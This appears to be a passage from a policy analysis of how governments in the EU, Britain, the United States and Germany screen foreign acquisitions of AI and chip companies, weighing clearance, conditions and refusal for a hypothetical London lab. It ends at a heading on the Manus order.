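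In the EU, national governments handled 4,773 foreign investment applications and cases opened by officials in 2025, up from 3,136 the year before. The law firm Gide's note *Foreign Investment Control in France and in the European Union* takes these numbers from the European Commission's latest annual report. Of the cases they formally screened, governments cleared 87 per cent without conditions and 9 per cent with conditions. They blocked about 1 per cent, and the parties withdrew the remaining 3 per cent.

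Countries vary widely around these averages. France attached conditions to 49 per cent of the deals that fell within its law. Research on critical technologies, the category that includes AI, made up 11 per cent of France's authorisations, down from 14 per cent in 2024.

MLex's *EU states saw 8% of FDI notifications go to in-depth review* (2025) reports that in 2024 the Commission assessed in detail about 8 per cent of the 477 investments national governments referred to it, or roughly 38. Among those involving critical technologies, 21 per cent concerned semiconductors and 26 per cent fell into a mixed category that includes AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released fifth annual report on screening of foreign direct investments*. At most about ten of the detailed assessments can therefore have involved AI.

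| | Britain, year to March 2026 | United States, 2025 | EU governments, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,220 notifications reviewed | 347 filings | 4,773 applications and official cases |
| Closer examination | 60 call-ins | 114 investigations | Not comparable between countries |
| Allowed with conditions | 8 | 15 | 9 per cent of cases formally screened |
| Forbidden | 1 | 2 | About 1 per cent |
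| Withdrawn | 4 | 61 notices, of which 51 refiled | 3 per cent |

### Deals missing from the totals

Counting only formal prohibitions understates how often governments stop deals. In 2025 companies withdrew 61 of their notices to CFIUS, nearly all of them after an investigation had begun. In most cases CFIUS had told the companies that the deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's terms. They filed again in 51 cases and abandoned the deal in ten, citing commercial reasons in three. In the other seven, either CFIUS could find no terms that would remove the risk or the companies rejected the terms it offered. Security objections ended more than three times as many deals through withdrawal as through a presidential order.

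The same pattern holds over a longer period. Between 2016 and 2025, companies filed 2,263 notices and withdrew 536 of them during an investigation, while presidents issued nine decisions. Many of the 536 were repeat attempts at the same deal, so the figure isn't a count of failed deals.

Outsiders learn little about any of these cases. With few exceptions, American law forbids CFIUS to reveal even that a company has filed, although the President must announce a decision publicly. In Britain, the government need not publish anything about a particular deal before it makes a final order, according to its *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). The public record therefore consists mostly of the harshest outcomes and whatever companies choose to disclose.

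No government counts officials' informal warnings or the buyers that a developer turns away before signing anything. Official totals therefore omit Anthropic's refusal of Saudi money in 2024, which was the kind of choice that screening is meant to encourage.

Some deals escape review because the parties don't report them. CFIUS found thousands of possible cases in 2025 through tips, news reports, classified intelligence and commercial databases. It looked into 90, opened formal inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. Its report doesn't give the industries involved. A small investment in a young AI company could easily be among the thousands that CFIUS did not pursue.

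### Decisions on chips and sensors

In July 2022, ministers blocked a deal under the NSI Act for the first time, stopping the University of Manchester from licensing two vision sensor designs, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. An ordinary camera sensor sends whole images to a separate processor. The SCAMP sensors have a tiny processor beside each pixel, so they can detect an edge or follow a moving object before any image leaves the chip. This saves time and power, which makes the design useful in small robots and drones.

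The licence would have let the Chinese company develop, manufacture and sell products based on the sensors. Ministers concluded that the technology could help build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten national security, and that the risk would arise as soon as the buyer received the intellectual property. They forbade the licence outright. Conditions on later use would have been hard to police in China. The sensor is a narrow-purpose component, and the case did not concern the training or release of models.

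The best-known US case involving an AI chip company is that of Rain AI, a Californian start-up backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Rain was designing chips that imitate some features of the brain to use less energy. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, led a $25 million investment in Rain in 2022. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that CFIUS had made the fund sell its stake, which went to an American investment firm.

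CFIUS never gave its reasons. The most likely one is concern that chip designs could pass through Saudi Arabia to China, because the United States was tightening its limits on chip exports to parts of the Middle East at the time. In 2024 Prosperity7 invested in Zhipu, a Chinese developer of general-purpose models. That shows the fund was willing to back both American and Chinese companies, though not that it would have passed on anything from Rain. The small size of the Rain investment offered little protection from review, since $25 million is far less than Gulf funds later put into OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. But Prosperity7 led Rain's round and may have had rights that the later funds gave up.

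The review of G42's investment in Cerebras ended differently. Cerebras, also based in California, makes exceptionally large chips for AI. In September 2024 it applied to list its shares, and its prospectus showed that G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had provided 87 per cent of its revenue in the first half of that year. G42 had also agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras's shares. Members of Congress had already objected to G42's past dealings with Chinese companies, including Huawei. G42 said it had ended those dealings.

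Cerebras and G42 notified CFIUS of G42's planned purchase of Cerebras shares. They then changed the terms to give G42 non-voting shares, and argued that CFIUS no longer had power to review the deal. Cerebras's stock market listing stalled while the question remained open. Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

G42 remained just as important a customer after it gave up the votes. A customer that provides most of a chipmaker's income can influence which products it develops, whatever shares the customer holds. CFIUS may have examined that relationship, but neither it nor the companies published the terms of the clearance. Companies can rewrite a deal during a review without accepting any formal condition, and the official figures don't show how often they do so. Cerebras had trained some small language models to demonstrate its machines, but investors and officials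 were interested in its chips.

SoftBank's purchase of Graphcore in July 2024 left even less of a record. Graphcore, based in Bristol, designed AI processors and had once hoped to compete with Nvidia. Investors had put in about $700 million and valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020, but sales were tiny and it needed more money. SoftBank, the Japanese group that owns most of the British chip designer Arm, reportedly paid around $600 million.

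The British government issued no final order when SoftBank bought Graphcore, so it attached no conditions to the deal under the National Security and Investment Act. Outsiders can't tell whether ministers called the deal in for review, because ministers don't have to publish clearances. Blocking the deal would probably have left Graphcore short of money, and its engineers could have left for other companies. When a developer is struggling, allowing a foreign purchase may keep more of its work in the country than blocking it would.

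### Business software and a research team

ServiceNow, an American software company, announced in November 2020 that it would buy Element AI of Montreal. Element's founders included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI. Element sold software and advice to banks, insurers and other businesses. The reported price was $230 million, less than the roughly $257 million Element had raised from investors.

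At the time, an American buyer of a Canadian company had to show a "net benefit" to Canada only if the target was worth about C$1.6 billion or more, and Element was worth far less. Ministers could still have ordered a national security review, but no order became public. ServiceNow kept many of the researchers and wound down most of the existing customer business. Canadian critics complained that public money had helped build a company whose patents and staff passed to a foreign owner.

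When it was sold, Element counted as a maker of narrow business tools because it did not train general models like those sold today. The research group that ServiceNow acquired later helped lead the project behind StarCoder, a family of code-writing language models released in 2023. A reviewer in 2020 could hardly have predicted StarCoder, but could have noticed that ServiceNow wanted Element's researchers more than its products.

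### Developers of general models

Security reviewers have published almost nothing about companies that train general-purpose models. China's one-line order against Meta's purchase of Manus is the closest example, but Manus built an agent on other companies' models. Cohere's merger with the German company Aleph Alpha does involve two language model developers.

In an earlier deal that attracted little attention, AMD bought the Finnish company Silo AI for about $665 million in August 2024. Silo mostly built AI systems for business customers, but it had also worked with academic researchers to train open language models for Finnish and other European languages. They used LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that the EU helped fund. The Finnish government announced no objection or conditions.

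Silo was not close to the frontier. Its best-known model, Poro, had 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights) and was trained on about one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the product of these two figures, which gives about 2 × 10^23 operations, a fiftieth of the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Because the weights were public, the sale could not have cost Finland access to the model, though Finland could have lost a team that knew how to train the next one.

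Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, has published more about general-model developers than security reviewers have. Besides Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI and Inflection, it looked at three investments in 2024. It found that it had no power to review Amazon's stake in Anthropic, because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small. It also found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, or Microsoft over Mistral. Because the CMA lacked jurisdiction in all three cases, it did not assess the investments' effects on competition, and safety was outside its remit.

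### Whether screening deters buyers

Screening could matter most by deterring offers. Economists cannot observe deterred offers directly, so they compare the number of takeovers in industries that a screening law covers with the number in other industries, before and after the law changes.

In *US National Security and De-globalization* (2023), David Godsell, Ugur Lel and Darius Miller studied a 2007 US law that strengthened CFIUS. They found that foreign takeovers in the industries most exposed to security review fell relative to those in other industries. But the law took effect just before the financial crisis, and the comparison removes the effect of the crisis only if it hit both groups of industries about equally.

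Vera Eichenauer and Feicheng Wang studied a wider group of rich countries in *Mild Deglobalization* (2024). They recorded which industries each country screened and when it began, then compared cross-border mergers and acquisitions across industries and over time. They also found a reduction, though a mild one, as their title suggests. Using many countries makes the result less dependent on a single event. But governments often extend screening to industries where foreign interest is already changing, so part of the fall might have happened anyway. China, for example, restricted its own companies' foreign purchases from 2016, just as several European governments were tightening their laws against Chinese buyers.

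Gide reports that foreign acquisitions in the EU rose by 8.5 per cent in 2024 and by a further 4 per cent in 2025, while more countries were bringing screening laws into operation. Greenfield projects, which many of those laws cover less fully, fell in both years. If screening were the main influence on investors, acquisitions should have done worse than greenfield projects. But acquisitions could still have fallen in the few industries that governments watch most closely.

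None of this evidence is specific to AI developers. There are too few of them for a reliable statistical comparison, and most of the data come from years before large language models had much commercial value. The studies also count acquisitions without assessing how dangerous each would have been. A 10 per cent fall in acquisitions could mean that hostile buyers stayed away, or that the paperwork deterred harmless ones. If a buyer licensed the technology and offered jobs to the developer's staff instead of buying the company, the data would show one fewer acquisition even though the buyer had obtained the technology.

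### Leaks, supply and the safety of models

Officials in all three systems worry mainly about technology reaching a rival and about losing access to something important. *EU's Fifth FDI Annual Report* (Grelier and Girard, 2025) lists critical technology as the risk behind 49 per cent of EU screening cases in 2024, infrastructure behind 26 per cent, the supply of essential inputs behind 20 per cent and sensitive data behind 9 per cent. MLex reports that fear of technology or knowledge leaking abroad often prompted the Commission's detailed assessments.

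British practice is similar. RUSI sorts the harms that ministers try to prevent into three groups: damage to critical infrastructure or dependence on others for it, weaker defence and intelligence capabilities, and transfers that would help an adversary. Ministers may impose conditions to protect supply even when the buyer comes from a friendly country. In 2025 the American company Quantum Design bought Oxford NanoScience, which makes refrigeration equipment that reaches very low temperatures for quantum research. Ministers required it to keep manufacturing in the United Kingdom and supplying customers from there.

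CFIUS publishes a longer list of concerns, including sabotage, espionage, access to personal data, fields with few alternative suppliers and the transfer of technology to third parties. Its examples include semiconductors, cyber security and biotechnology, but not AI. A 2022 presidential order names AI among the technologies in which CFIUS should protect American leadership. Leadership here means staying ahead of other countries, which a company can do with a poorly tested model.

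No published screening decision discussed here mentions whether an AI model is safe, how its developer tests it or who decides when to release it. This is weak evidence of what reviewers discuss in private, because British notices give reasons in only a few lines and CFIUS normally gives none. But the subject probably seldom came up, since targets such as chip designers and sensor laboratories do not release frontier models.

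A reviewer could probably fit some safety concerns under the existing headings. Sabotage would cover the risk that a hostile owner hides harmful behaviour in a model that hospitals or power companies use, and loss of supply would cover the risk that the owner withdraws the model. Neither heading covers the risk that a friendly owner shortens testing.

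## Choosing between clearance, conditions and refusal

After examining a sale, a government can clear it, attach conditions or forbid it. Under the NSI Act, British ministers can impose conditions or a ban only if they reasonably consider doing so necessary and proportionate to deal with a risk to national security. If conditions would remove the risk, a ban is hard to defend in court. If there is no such risk, ministers must clear the sale, even if they think it is bad for the economy.

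### The case for clearance

Founders and early investors often expect to earn their return by selling the company. A government that frequently blocks sales makes shares in the country's start-ups less valuable, and founders may register their next company elsewhere. Clearance also requires little work from the state, because officials have nothing to monitor afterwards.

Hall, a computer scientist who co-wrote a review of the AI industry for the British government in 2017, argues in *Maintaining the UK's lead in AI technology* that British companies bought by foreign investors have often kept their staff and presence in the country. Her example, DeepMind, supports the point about jobs, since Google kept the London lab open and expanded it. But daily control of Gemini moved to California in 2026 even though the London office remained, so a promise to keep jobs in Britain would not have kept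 control of Gemini there.

Clearance is hard to reverse. Under the NSI Act, ministers can normally reopen a cleared deal only if someone gave them false or misleading information. Clearance makes most sense when the developer is running out of money and has already published its best models, and the buyer is unlikely to leak the technology.

### Hogarth's case for refusal

Ian Hogarth published "AI Nationalism" in June 2018, five years before he became chair of the government taskforce that grew into the AI Security Institute. He listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly in order of how often governments had done them. Funding research came first, while blocking foreign takeovers, investments and partnerships came near the end, followed by nationalisation. He expected governments to use the measures at the end of the list much more.

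His argument about DeepMind starts from the claim that machine learning will change the economy, war and science so much that countries without a leading AI company will depend on those that have one. In 2018, only the United States and China had such companies. Those two countries could tax the profits, while others might have to bargain for a share. DeepMind was Britain's best candidate for such a company, and Britain had let Google buy it.

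Hogarth conceded that Google had been an excellent parent, giving DeepMind money, computing power and access to its researchers, and that the founders had probably chosen the most ambitious path open to them in 2014. He still found it "hard to believe" that Britain would not be better off with an independent DeepMind. He raised the possibility that the government could buy the lab back, and guessed that this might cost between $5 billion and $50 billion. In the long run, he wanted DeepMind to become an international non-profit.

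Hogarth's case is mainly about national wealth and bargaining power, so much of it falls outside the NSI Act. A minister who blocked a sale to keep future tax revenue in Britain would probably lose in court. Hogarth also asked what the government would do when foreign companies made offers for other promising British firms, including Graphcore and Darktrace, a cyber security company. Both are now foreign-owned, Graphcore by SoftBank and Darktrace by Thoma Bravo, an American private equity firm that bought it in 2024 for about $5.3 billion.

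In a 2024 assessment of the essay, the AI Now Institute called Hogarth prescient, because talk of an AI arms race had become common and technological sovereignty was now an important theme for British politicians of all parties. But it argued that this way of thinking had led British policy in an unproductive direction. Ministers wanted Britain to rank third behind the United States and China, and they judged success largely by frontier research. They had no clear account of what an AI industry should do for the rest of the economy, and evidence that British businesses were using AI was uneven.

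The institute also points out that Britain lacks the large domestic investors other countries have, and reforms to make pension funds invest more in such companies have been slow. If so, blocking one sale solves little, because a developer that can't raise enough money at home will soon look for another foreign buyer. The criticism is less convincing as an answer to worries about safety, because a country whose businesses make little use of AI may still want a say in how a lab in its capital tests a dangerous model.

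### The money an independent developer needs

Hogarth estimated that DeepMind would have needed close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018 to carry out its plans without Google. He called this a "tall order" for a company with no revenue in 2014, though by 2018 he thought investors might have provided it. Computing costs in the hundreds of millions still looked small next to a government's budget, and he believed Britain or Canada could in theory compete with the largest countries. He asked what would happen if Britain spent an amount close to its £45 billion defence budget on AI.

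That sum would now be less than a third of the $205 billion that Alphabet may spend on capital projects in 2026. Britain's Sovereign AI fund, which the government created to invest in domestic AI companies, has up to £500 million, or little more than one day of Alphabet's planned spending. The £3 billion offer for the hypothetical London lab is six times the size of the fund.

The comparison overstates what a single developer needs, because Alphabet's data centres also run its search engine, YouTube and the software of its cloud customers. Mistral, the French developer, operates on far less. The €3 billion it raised in September 2026, at a valuation of €21 billion (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*), would cover about six days of Alphabet's spending.

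No other company controls Mistral, and its shareholders come from several countries. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in 2025 for about 11 per cent, and American venture funds, Nvidia and the French public investment bank also hold shares. Governments help by buying its products. Germany's digital ministry, BMDS, announced that France, Germany, Mistral and the German software company SAP would sign a binding agreement by mid-2026, and that public administrations would start using the resulting systems between 2026 and 2030. Such demand is growing. Fortune (2026) lists Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that want alternatives to American and Chinese AI.

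An independent developer has a better chance of surviving today than DeepMind had in 2014. But Mistral's models trail the best American ones, and more customers won't necessarily close the gap. Hogarth praised OpenAI in 2018 as a step towards his ideal because it was a non-profit. A year later OpenAI created a profit-making arm to raise money for computing power, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. An independent DeepMind would probably have needed a similar backer.

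A government that refuses a friendly buyer should know who will pay for the developer's next model. It should also expect the buyer to license the technology and hire the staff instead. The developer's funding matters much less when the buyer is likely to pass the model's weights to a hostile state. Britain would be safer with a weak or even bankrupt lab than with a well-funded one whose best model that state's armed forces could run.

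### Whether a domestic owner would be safer

There is little evidence that an owner from the host state would run the developer more carefully than a foreign one, though people who want to block a sale on safety grounds usually assume this. Competition pushes every owner towards early release, and a government with a national champion may become less willing to restrain it.

In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the developers of general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had each lobbied their own government. The EU eventually adopted binding rules. A government that owned shares in a developer would have a financial reason to argue for weaker rules.

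A domestic buyer may be worse at guarding the weights than a large foreign technology company, and it can sell the developer abroad a few years later. But the host state can enforce its rules more easily against a domestic owner. It can fine the owner, question its directors and seize its property, and no foreign government can order the owner to disobey. This helps only if the host state has rules to enforce. Britain has no law that requires developers to submit their models for testing, so blocking a foreign buyer today would mainly make a future law easier to enforce.

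### Conditions in Britain and the United States

A British final order can require or forbid certain actions by a company and appoint someone to supervise. It can also cover conduct abroad if the company does business in Britain, so ministers could bind an American parent that sells to British customers. Ministers must keep each order under review and can change it.

Most British conditions protect supply, sites or secrets. Compliance with the 2025 order that kept Oxford NanoScience's manufacturing in Britain is easy to check, since an inspector can visit the factory and ask customers whether they received their refrigerators. In January 2024 ministers set conditions on the stake in Vodafone held by e&, a telecoms group controlled by the Emirati state. Vodafone had to create a national security committee to oversee its sensitive work and meet requirements on the membership of its board.

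A condition can be too weak even when the buyer complies with it. In 2019 ministers allowed Advent, an American private equity firm, to buy the British defence company Cobham for £4 billion. Advent promised to protect sensitive information and to warn the government before it sold parts of the business, but the promise of a warning did not give ministers the right to stop a sale. Within about 18 months Advent had agreed to sell much of the company in pieces.

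In the United States, CFIUS usually sets its conditions in a national security agreement, a contract between the companies and the government. The company may have to appoint a security officer whom the government approves, pay an outside auditor and report every breach. In 2024 CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, the American phone company controlled by Deutsche Telekom of Germany. T-Mobile had broken its 2018 agreement by failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and by not reporting some of the incidents promptly. CFIUS was willing to punish a company with an owner from an allied country, but it relied partly on the company to report its own failures.

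Since February 2025, American policy has discouraged open-ended agreements. The America First Investment Policy says terms should generally consist of concrete actions that a company can finish within a set time. Removing a foreign supplier's equipment is such an action, but testing each new model before release is not, because the duty lasts as long as the developer keeps making models.

### Walled-off boards and golden shares

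The Pentagon has a stricter method for foreign-owned companies that do classified work. Under a proxy agreement, American citizens with security clearance vote the foreign parent's shares and run the business. The parent keeps a say in only a few matters, such as selling the company, merging it or declaring bankruptcy. A special security agreement is looser, giving the parent a seat on the board but putting classified work under government-approved American directors. The British defence company BAE Systems owns its American business under such an agreement.

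These arrangements work because the Pentagon can withdraw the company's clearance, which would end its classified contracts. The London lab's main customers are not government departments, so Britain would have no similar leverage. The parent of a defence subsidiary also needs little from it except profits. An AI company buys a lab mostly to combine the lab's researchers and models with its own, and strict separation would remove much of the reason for paying £3 billion.

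A golden share gives its holder, usually a government, a veto over named decisions. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel for $14.9 billion in June 2025, the American government received one. The President can veto moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, transferring production or jobs abroad, or cutting the roughly $11 billion that Nippon Steel promised to invest by 2028. Within three months, US Steel announced that it would stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The commerce secretary objected, and the company dropped the plan.

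The veto was effective because closing a mill is a single decision that someone has to announce. Safety at an AI developer often gets worse through many small decisions, such as shortening a test or leaving a vacancy unfilled, none of which would go to the holder of a golden share for approval. A veto over model releases is closer to the American veto over mill closures, because a release is also a single decision with a date.

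Golden shares are less secure under European law. In 2003 the EU's highest court ruled against Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA, because the government's powers could deter investors from other member states. A year earlier it had accepted Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies, because the Belgian government had to base any objection on objective criteria, give its reasons within a deadline and defend it in court. An EU government that wanted a veto over a developer's decisions would need to define it just as narrowly.

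### SoftBank's promises on Arm

The American food company Kraft said during its 2010 bid for the British chocolate maker Cadbury that it expected to keep a factory near Bristol open. It abandoned the plan within days of winning. The Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for British public companies, publicly criticised Kraft but could not make it reopen the factory. The Panel later introduced binding promises called post-offer undertakings.

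SoftBank gave undertakings of this kind in 2016, when it bought the chip designer Arm for £24 billion. It promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge for five years and to at least double Arm's British staff by the end of that period. The Panel could go to court if SoftBank broke the terms. When the undertakings expired in September 2021, SoftBank reported that it had met them.

Six months later, Arm announced plans to cut up to 15 per cent of its workforce, mostly in Britain and the United States. In 2023 it listed its shares in New York, although British ministers had long campaigned for London. SoftBank's promises covered neither the cuts nor the listing. SoftBank kept to terms that anyone could check by counting employees, but those terms gave Britain no lasting influence over the company. Such terms would also not have been available for the London lab, which is private, because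 the Panel's rules mainly cover public companies.

### The Cohere and Aleph Alpha merger

The most recent attempt to protect a host state's interests in a language model developer is in Germany. Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, agreed to buy Aleph Alpha in April 2026. Aleph Alpha once looked like a German rival to OpenAI, but it has since given up large general models for specialised business applications, according to Mukherjee and Pasquini. dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reports that the company still trains models and in October released one called Kolibri for public administration and industry. Germany's main risk is therefore losing a skilled team and a company that supplies its public offices.

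Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed the final agreement on 16 September 2026. They call the deal a merger, but a source told BetaKit in April that Cohere, the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha. The combined company will keep Cohere's name, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will become a research centre. Two Aleph Alpha managers will become chief operating officer and chief research officer, so a German team will at first have real influence over research.

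Cohere (2026) announced "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" as part of the agreement. Some details became public on 26 November. *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* (Knauth, 2026) reports that Germany will buy a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro and receive extensive special rights. A digital ministry spokesperson said Cohere had committed to helping make Germany more competitive in AI and to securing jobs, research and investment there. The government is also considering a larger stake.

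The full terms are not public, so it isn't known whether Germany can veto a later sale of Cohere to an American company, how long Germany's rights last or what happens if Cohere breaks its commitments. None of the published commitments covers model testing, model release or the security of the weights. They resemble SoftBank's promises on Arm, but a commitment to "secure" jobs is harder to measure than SoftBank's promise to double them.

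The German stake has one advantage over conditions that bind only a local subsidiary. The government will hold its rights in the parent company, so moving staff or research from Heidelberg to Toronto would not by itself put the decisions beyond the reach of those rights. Whether Germany can influence those decisions depends on the terms of the stake, which are unpublished.

Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, may have more influence than the government. It was already a large shareholder in Aleph Alpha and promised €500 million for Cohere's next funding round. Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* says Cohere will offer a service on Schwarz's cloud, STACKIT. heise online's *Oh, How Nice It Is With Canada* judges that the deal would probably not have happened without Schwarz. By late October, according to Rhein-Zeitung's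 *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026), the group was investing heavily in Cohere. As both an investor and a supplier of computing power, Schwarz can put pressure on Cohere, but it will do so for its own business.

Cohere's finance chief told Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) that the company would commit to working with European infrastructure and meet Europe's sovereignty requirements. That addresses the fear that an American cloud company could cut off German offices. It gives Germany little protection against a Canadian order to Cohere, though such an order seems unlikely.

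Potter (2026) reported in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* that the deal still needed regulatory approval when the companies signed it, and that they expected to close it before the end of the year. No clearance was publicly known by late November.

### Five conditions for the London lab

Suppose British ministers want to allow the American company's £3 billion offer for the invented London lab but keep some say over safety. They could require the lab and its new parent to accept these terms for ten years:

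- A committee in London must approve every public release of the lab's models. Most of its members must be people whom the government has approved and the parent does not employ.
- The AI Security Institute must receive each new model at least 30 working days before release, including a version without the filters that block harmful answers.
- The lab must keep its model weights only in named data centres that meet a set security standard, record every copy and get permission before sending one abroad.
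- The parent must tell the government 30 days before starting any training run expected to use more than 10^25 operations.
- The lab must spend at least £20 million a year, rising with inflation, on research into the safety of its most capable models.

The table tests each condition against things the parent might lawfully do after the sale.

| Condition | Parent moves staff to California | Parent cuts the lab's funds | Parent trains the next model abroad |
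|---|---|---|---|
| Local approval of releases | The committee keeps its vote but loses its best advisers | The vote stands, with less evidence behind it | Fails unless the condition covers successor models |
| Testing before release | Still works | Still works, with less help from the lab's engineers | Works only if it covers the parent's models too |
| Secure storage of weights | Staff abroad will ask for access | Works if the security standard is fixed | Protects only the old weights |
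| Notice of large training runs | Still works | Still works | Works only if it binds the parent |
| Fixed safety budget | The researchers may leave, though the money stays | Works, because the sum is fixed | Pays for research on outdated models |

Training abroad is the most serious threat, because it affects all five conditions. The parent could leave the London lab in charge of its current model and build the next one in California with the same ideas. Ministers could reduce this risk by defining a successor broadly, for example as any model that uses the lab's weights, code or unpublished research, or that the parent trains with more than 20 of the lab's former staff. The parent would resist, because a few transfers could bring its main product under a British order. A compromise might cover only models that the parent sells in Britain.

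Staff are harder to keep in the country because an order can't stop engineers from accepting jobs in California. It can require the parent to keep a minimum number of researchers in London, and SoftBank made a similar commitment when it bought Arm. But the parent could still meet that number after the 20 people who lead training had left. A better condition would require the parent to report the departure of anyone on a short, confidential list of key staff, and would let ministers review the order if several of them left.

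The safety budget needs to be a fixed sum because a percentage shrinks with the rest of the lab. If the lab must devote 10 per cent of a £200 million research budget to safety, a parent that halves the research budget also cuts safety spending from £20 million to £10 million. Computing time should have its own minimum, since the parent could raise the price it charges the lab for its machines, and the fixed sum would then buy less. The parent can also count ordinary work as safety research, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, and former members said they had never received anything close to that share.

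Ministers could adopt a published standard for protecting the weights. In 2024 the American research institute RAND described five levels of security, from stopping amateur hackers to withstanding the most determined efforts of the most capable states. A ban on sending copies abroad would give Britain the most security, but the parent would then have to serve customers worldwide from British data centres, so it would probably lower its offer or withdraw. If ministers allow one copy to leave, they will need the American government's cooperation to inspect the data centre that receives it.

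An American order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could also clash with the testing condition, because British testers are foreign persons. The parent might have to choose between breaking American law and breaking its promise to Britain. The conflict is less likely if the London company trains the model on British machines and gives the testers access itself. Ministers could ask the parent to obtain any American licence before the sale closes, but Washington could later withdraw the licence.

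The NSI Act would support some of these conditions better than others. Protecting weights from theft is an ordinary national security aim. Requiring the developer to test models and give notice of training runs is easy to defend if officials focus on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A British veto over every release is harder to justify, because most releases carry no such risk, and ministers might have to limit it to models that fail a security test. The safety budget is the hardest to justify, because ministers would have to explain why national security requires £20 million of research rather than some other amount.

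### Noticing and punishing a breach

Some breaches would be obvious. If the lab released a model without giving it to the institute, officials would know the same day. They could just as easily check whether the committee had given its approval.

A hidden training run is harder to find, and its size makes it easier to detect only if inspectors can see the machines. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically achieve around 40 per cent of that in training. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations, the size of the lab's latest, would need about 14,500 chips for 100 days. They would draw roughly 20 megawatts, so a run in Britain would show up in electricity and cloud bills. If the run took place in the parent's American data centres, among hundreds of thousands of other chips, British officials would probably learn of it only from the parent or an employee.

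Theft of the weights and misuse of the safety budget could go unnoticed for years. The order could place a security officer who reports to the government in the lab, give outside auditors access to the copying records and accounts, and make a named director sign a yearly statement. It should also let employees go directly to officials without breaking their contracts, because researchers would often be the first to know that a test had been cut short.

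Someone in government also has to read the reports for ten years. The AI Now Institute, citing another think tank, counts 11 British growth plans or industrial strategies between 2010 and 2023, under nine business secretaries and seven chancellors. A condition that depends on one minister's interest could easily lapse within a year or two, so the order should give this job to a permanent team with its own budget.

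A business that breaks a final order faces the same maximum fine as one that completes a notifiable purchase without approval. For the lab alone, the maximum would be £10 million, which a large parent might treat as a cost of releasing a model early. If the order also binds a parent with worldwide sales of £300 billion, the maximum rises to 5 per cent of those sales, or £15 billion. Ministers can add daily fines while a breach continues and ask a court to enforce the order. Individuals can go to prison, but that threat matters most to managers who live in Britain, and they may not have made the decision.

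A fine also comes too late if a model is already public or someone has copied the weights. The order could instead require the parent to pay part of the price into an account held by a third party, which would release the money over ten years if the auditors found no serious breach. With £300 million in the account, a tenth of the offer, a serious breach would cost the parent money without a long court case. No British final order on an AI company is known to include such a term, and ministers would have to show that it was proportionate.

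For the American offer, an official could reasonably recommend conditions on testing, secure storage and notice of training runs, all binding on the parent company. Local approval of releases is also worth asking for if the buyer would accept a narrow version. If the buyer refuses even the testing condition, the government should, before blocking the sale, find out whether another investor would fund the lab.

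The Gulf fund has no AI lab of its own, so it has less reason than an American technology company to move the researchers or train the next model elsewhere, and conditions on the London company might last longer. Its other investments matter more. If the state that owns the fund also owns an AI developer with Chinese partners, the risk that the weights will leak could justify a refusal, and no promise about testing would reduce that risk.

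## Reversing a deal that has already closed

A government that objects to a sale only after it has closed has to take the company back from a buyer who has paid for it and may have begun merging it into another business. China did this in 2026, when it made Meta give up Manus. Manus became independent again eight months after Meta bought it, but Meta kept whatever its engineers had learned in that time.

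### Manus leaves China

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect, Manus's parent company, in China in 2022. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the company's first product as a browser extension that gave users several AI models through one interface. The company raised $10 million in 2024, then built an agent and released it to invited users in March 2025. Videos of the agent carrying out long tasks on people's computers spread quickly. Benchmark invested the next month in a round that valued the company at $500 million.

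The investment caused trouble in both countries. In May, the Republican senator John Cornyn attacked Benchmark for putting American money into a Chinese AI company, according to Fortune (2025). That summer, Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore, cut most of its team in China and closed its service there. *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes the controversy this caused. Manus had relied on Chinese engineers and infrastructure to grow, and it dropped its Chinese ties soon after taking American money.

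Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025, just after Manus had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. Meta planned to build the agent into its own products, while Manus would keep selling subscriptions under its own name. Xiao said that the sale would not change "how Manus works or how decisions are made". Associated Press' *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025) reports that Meta also promised to leave no Chinese shareholders in the company and to end its remaining operations in China. These promises answered critics like Cornyn, but for Beijing they meant that the sale would remove the company's last formal ties to China.

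### The inquiry, the travel ban and the order

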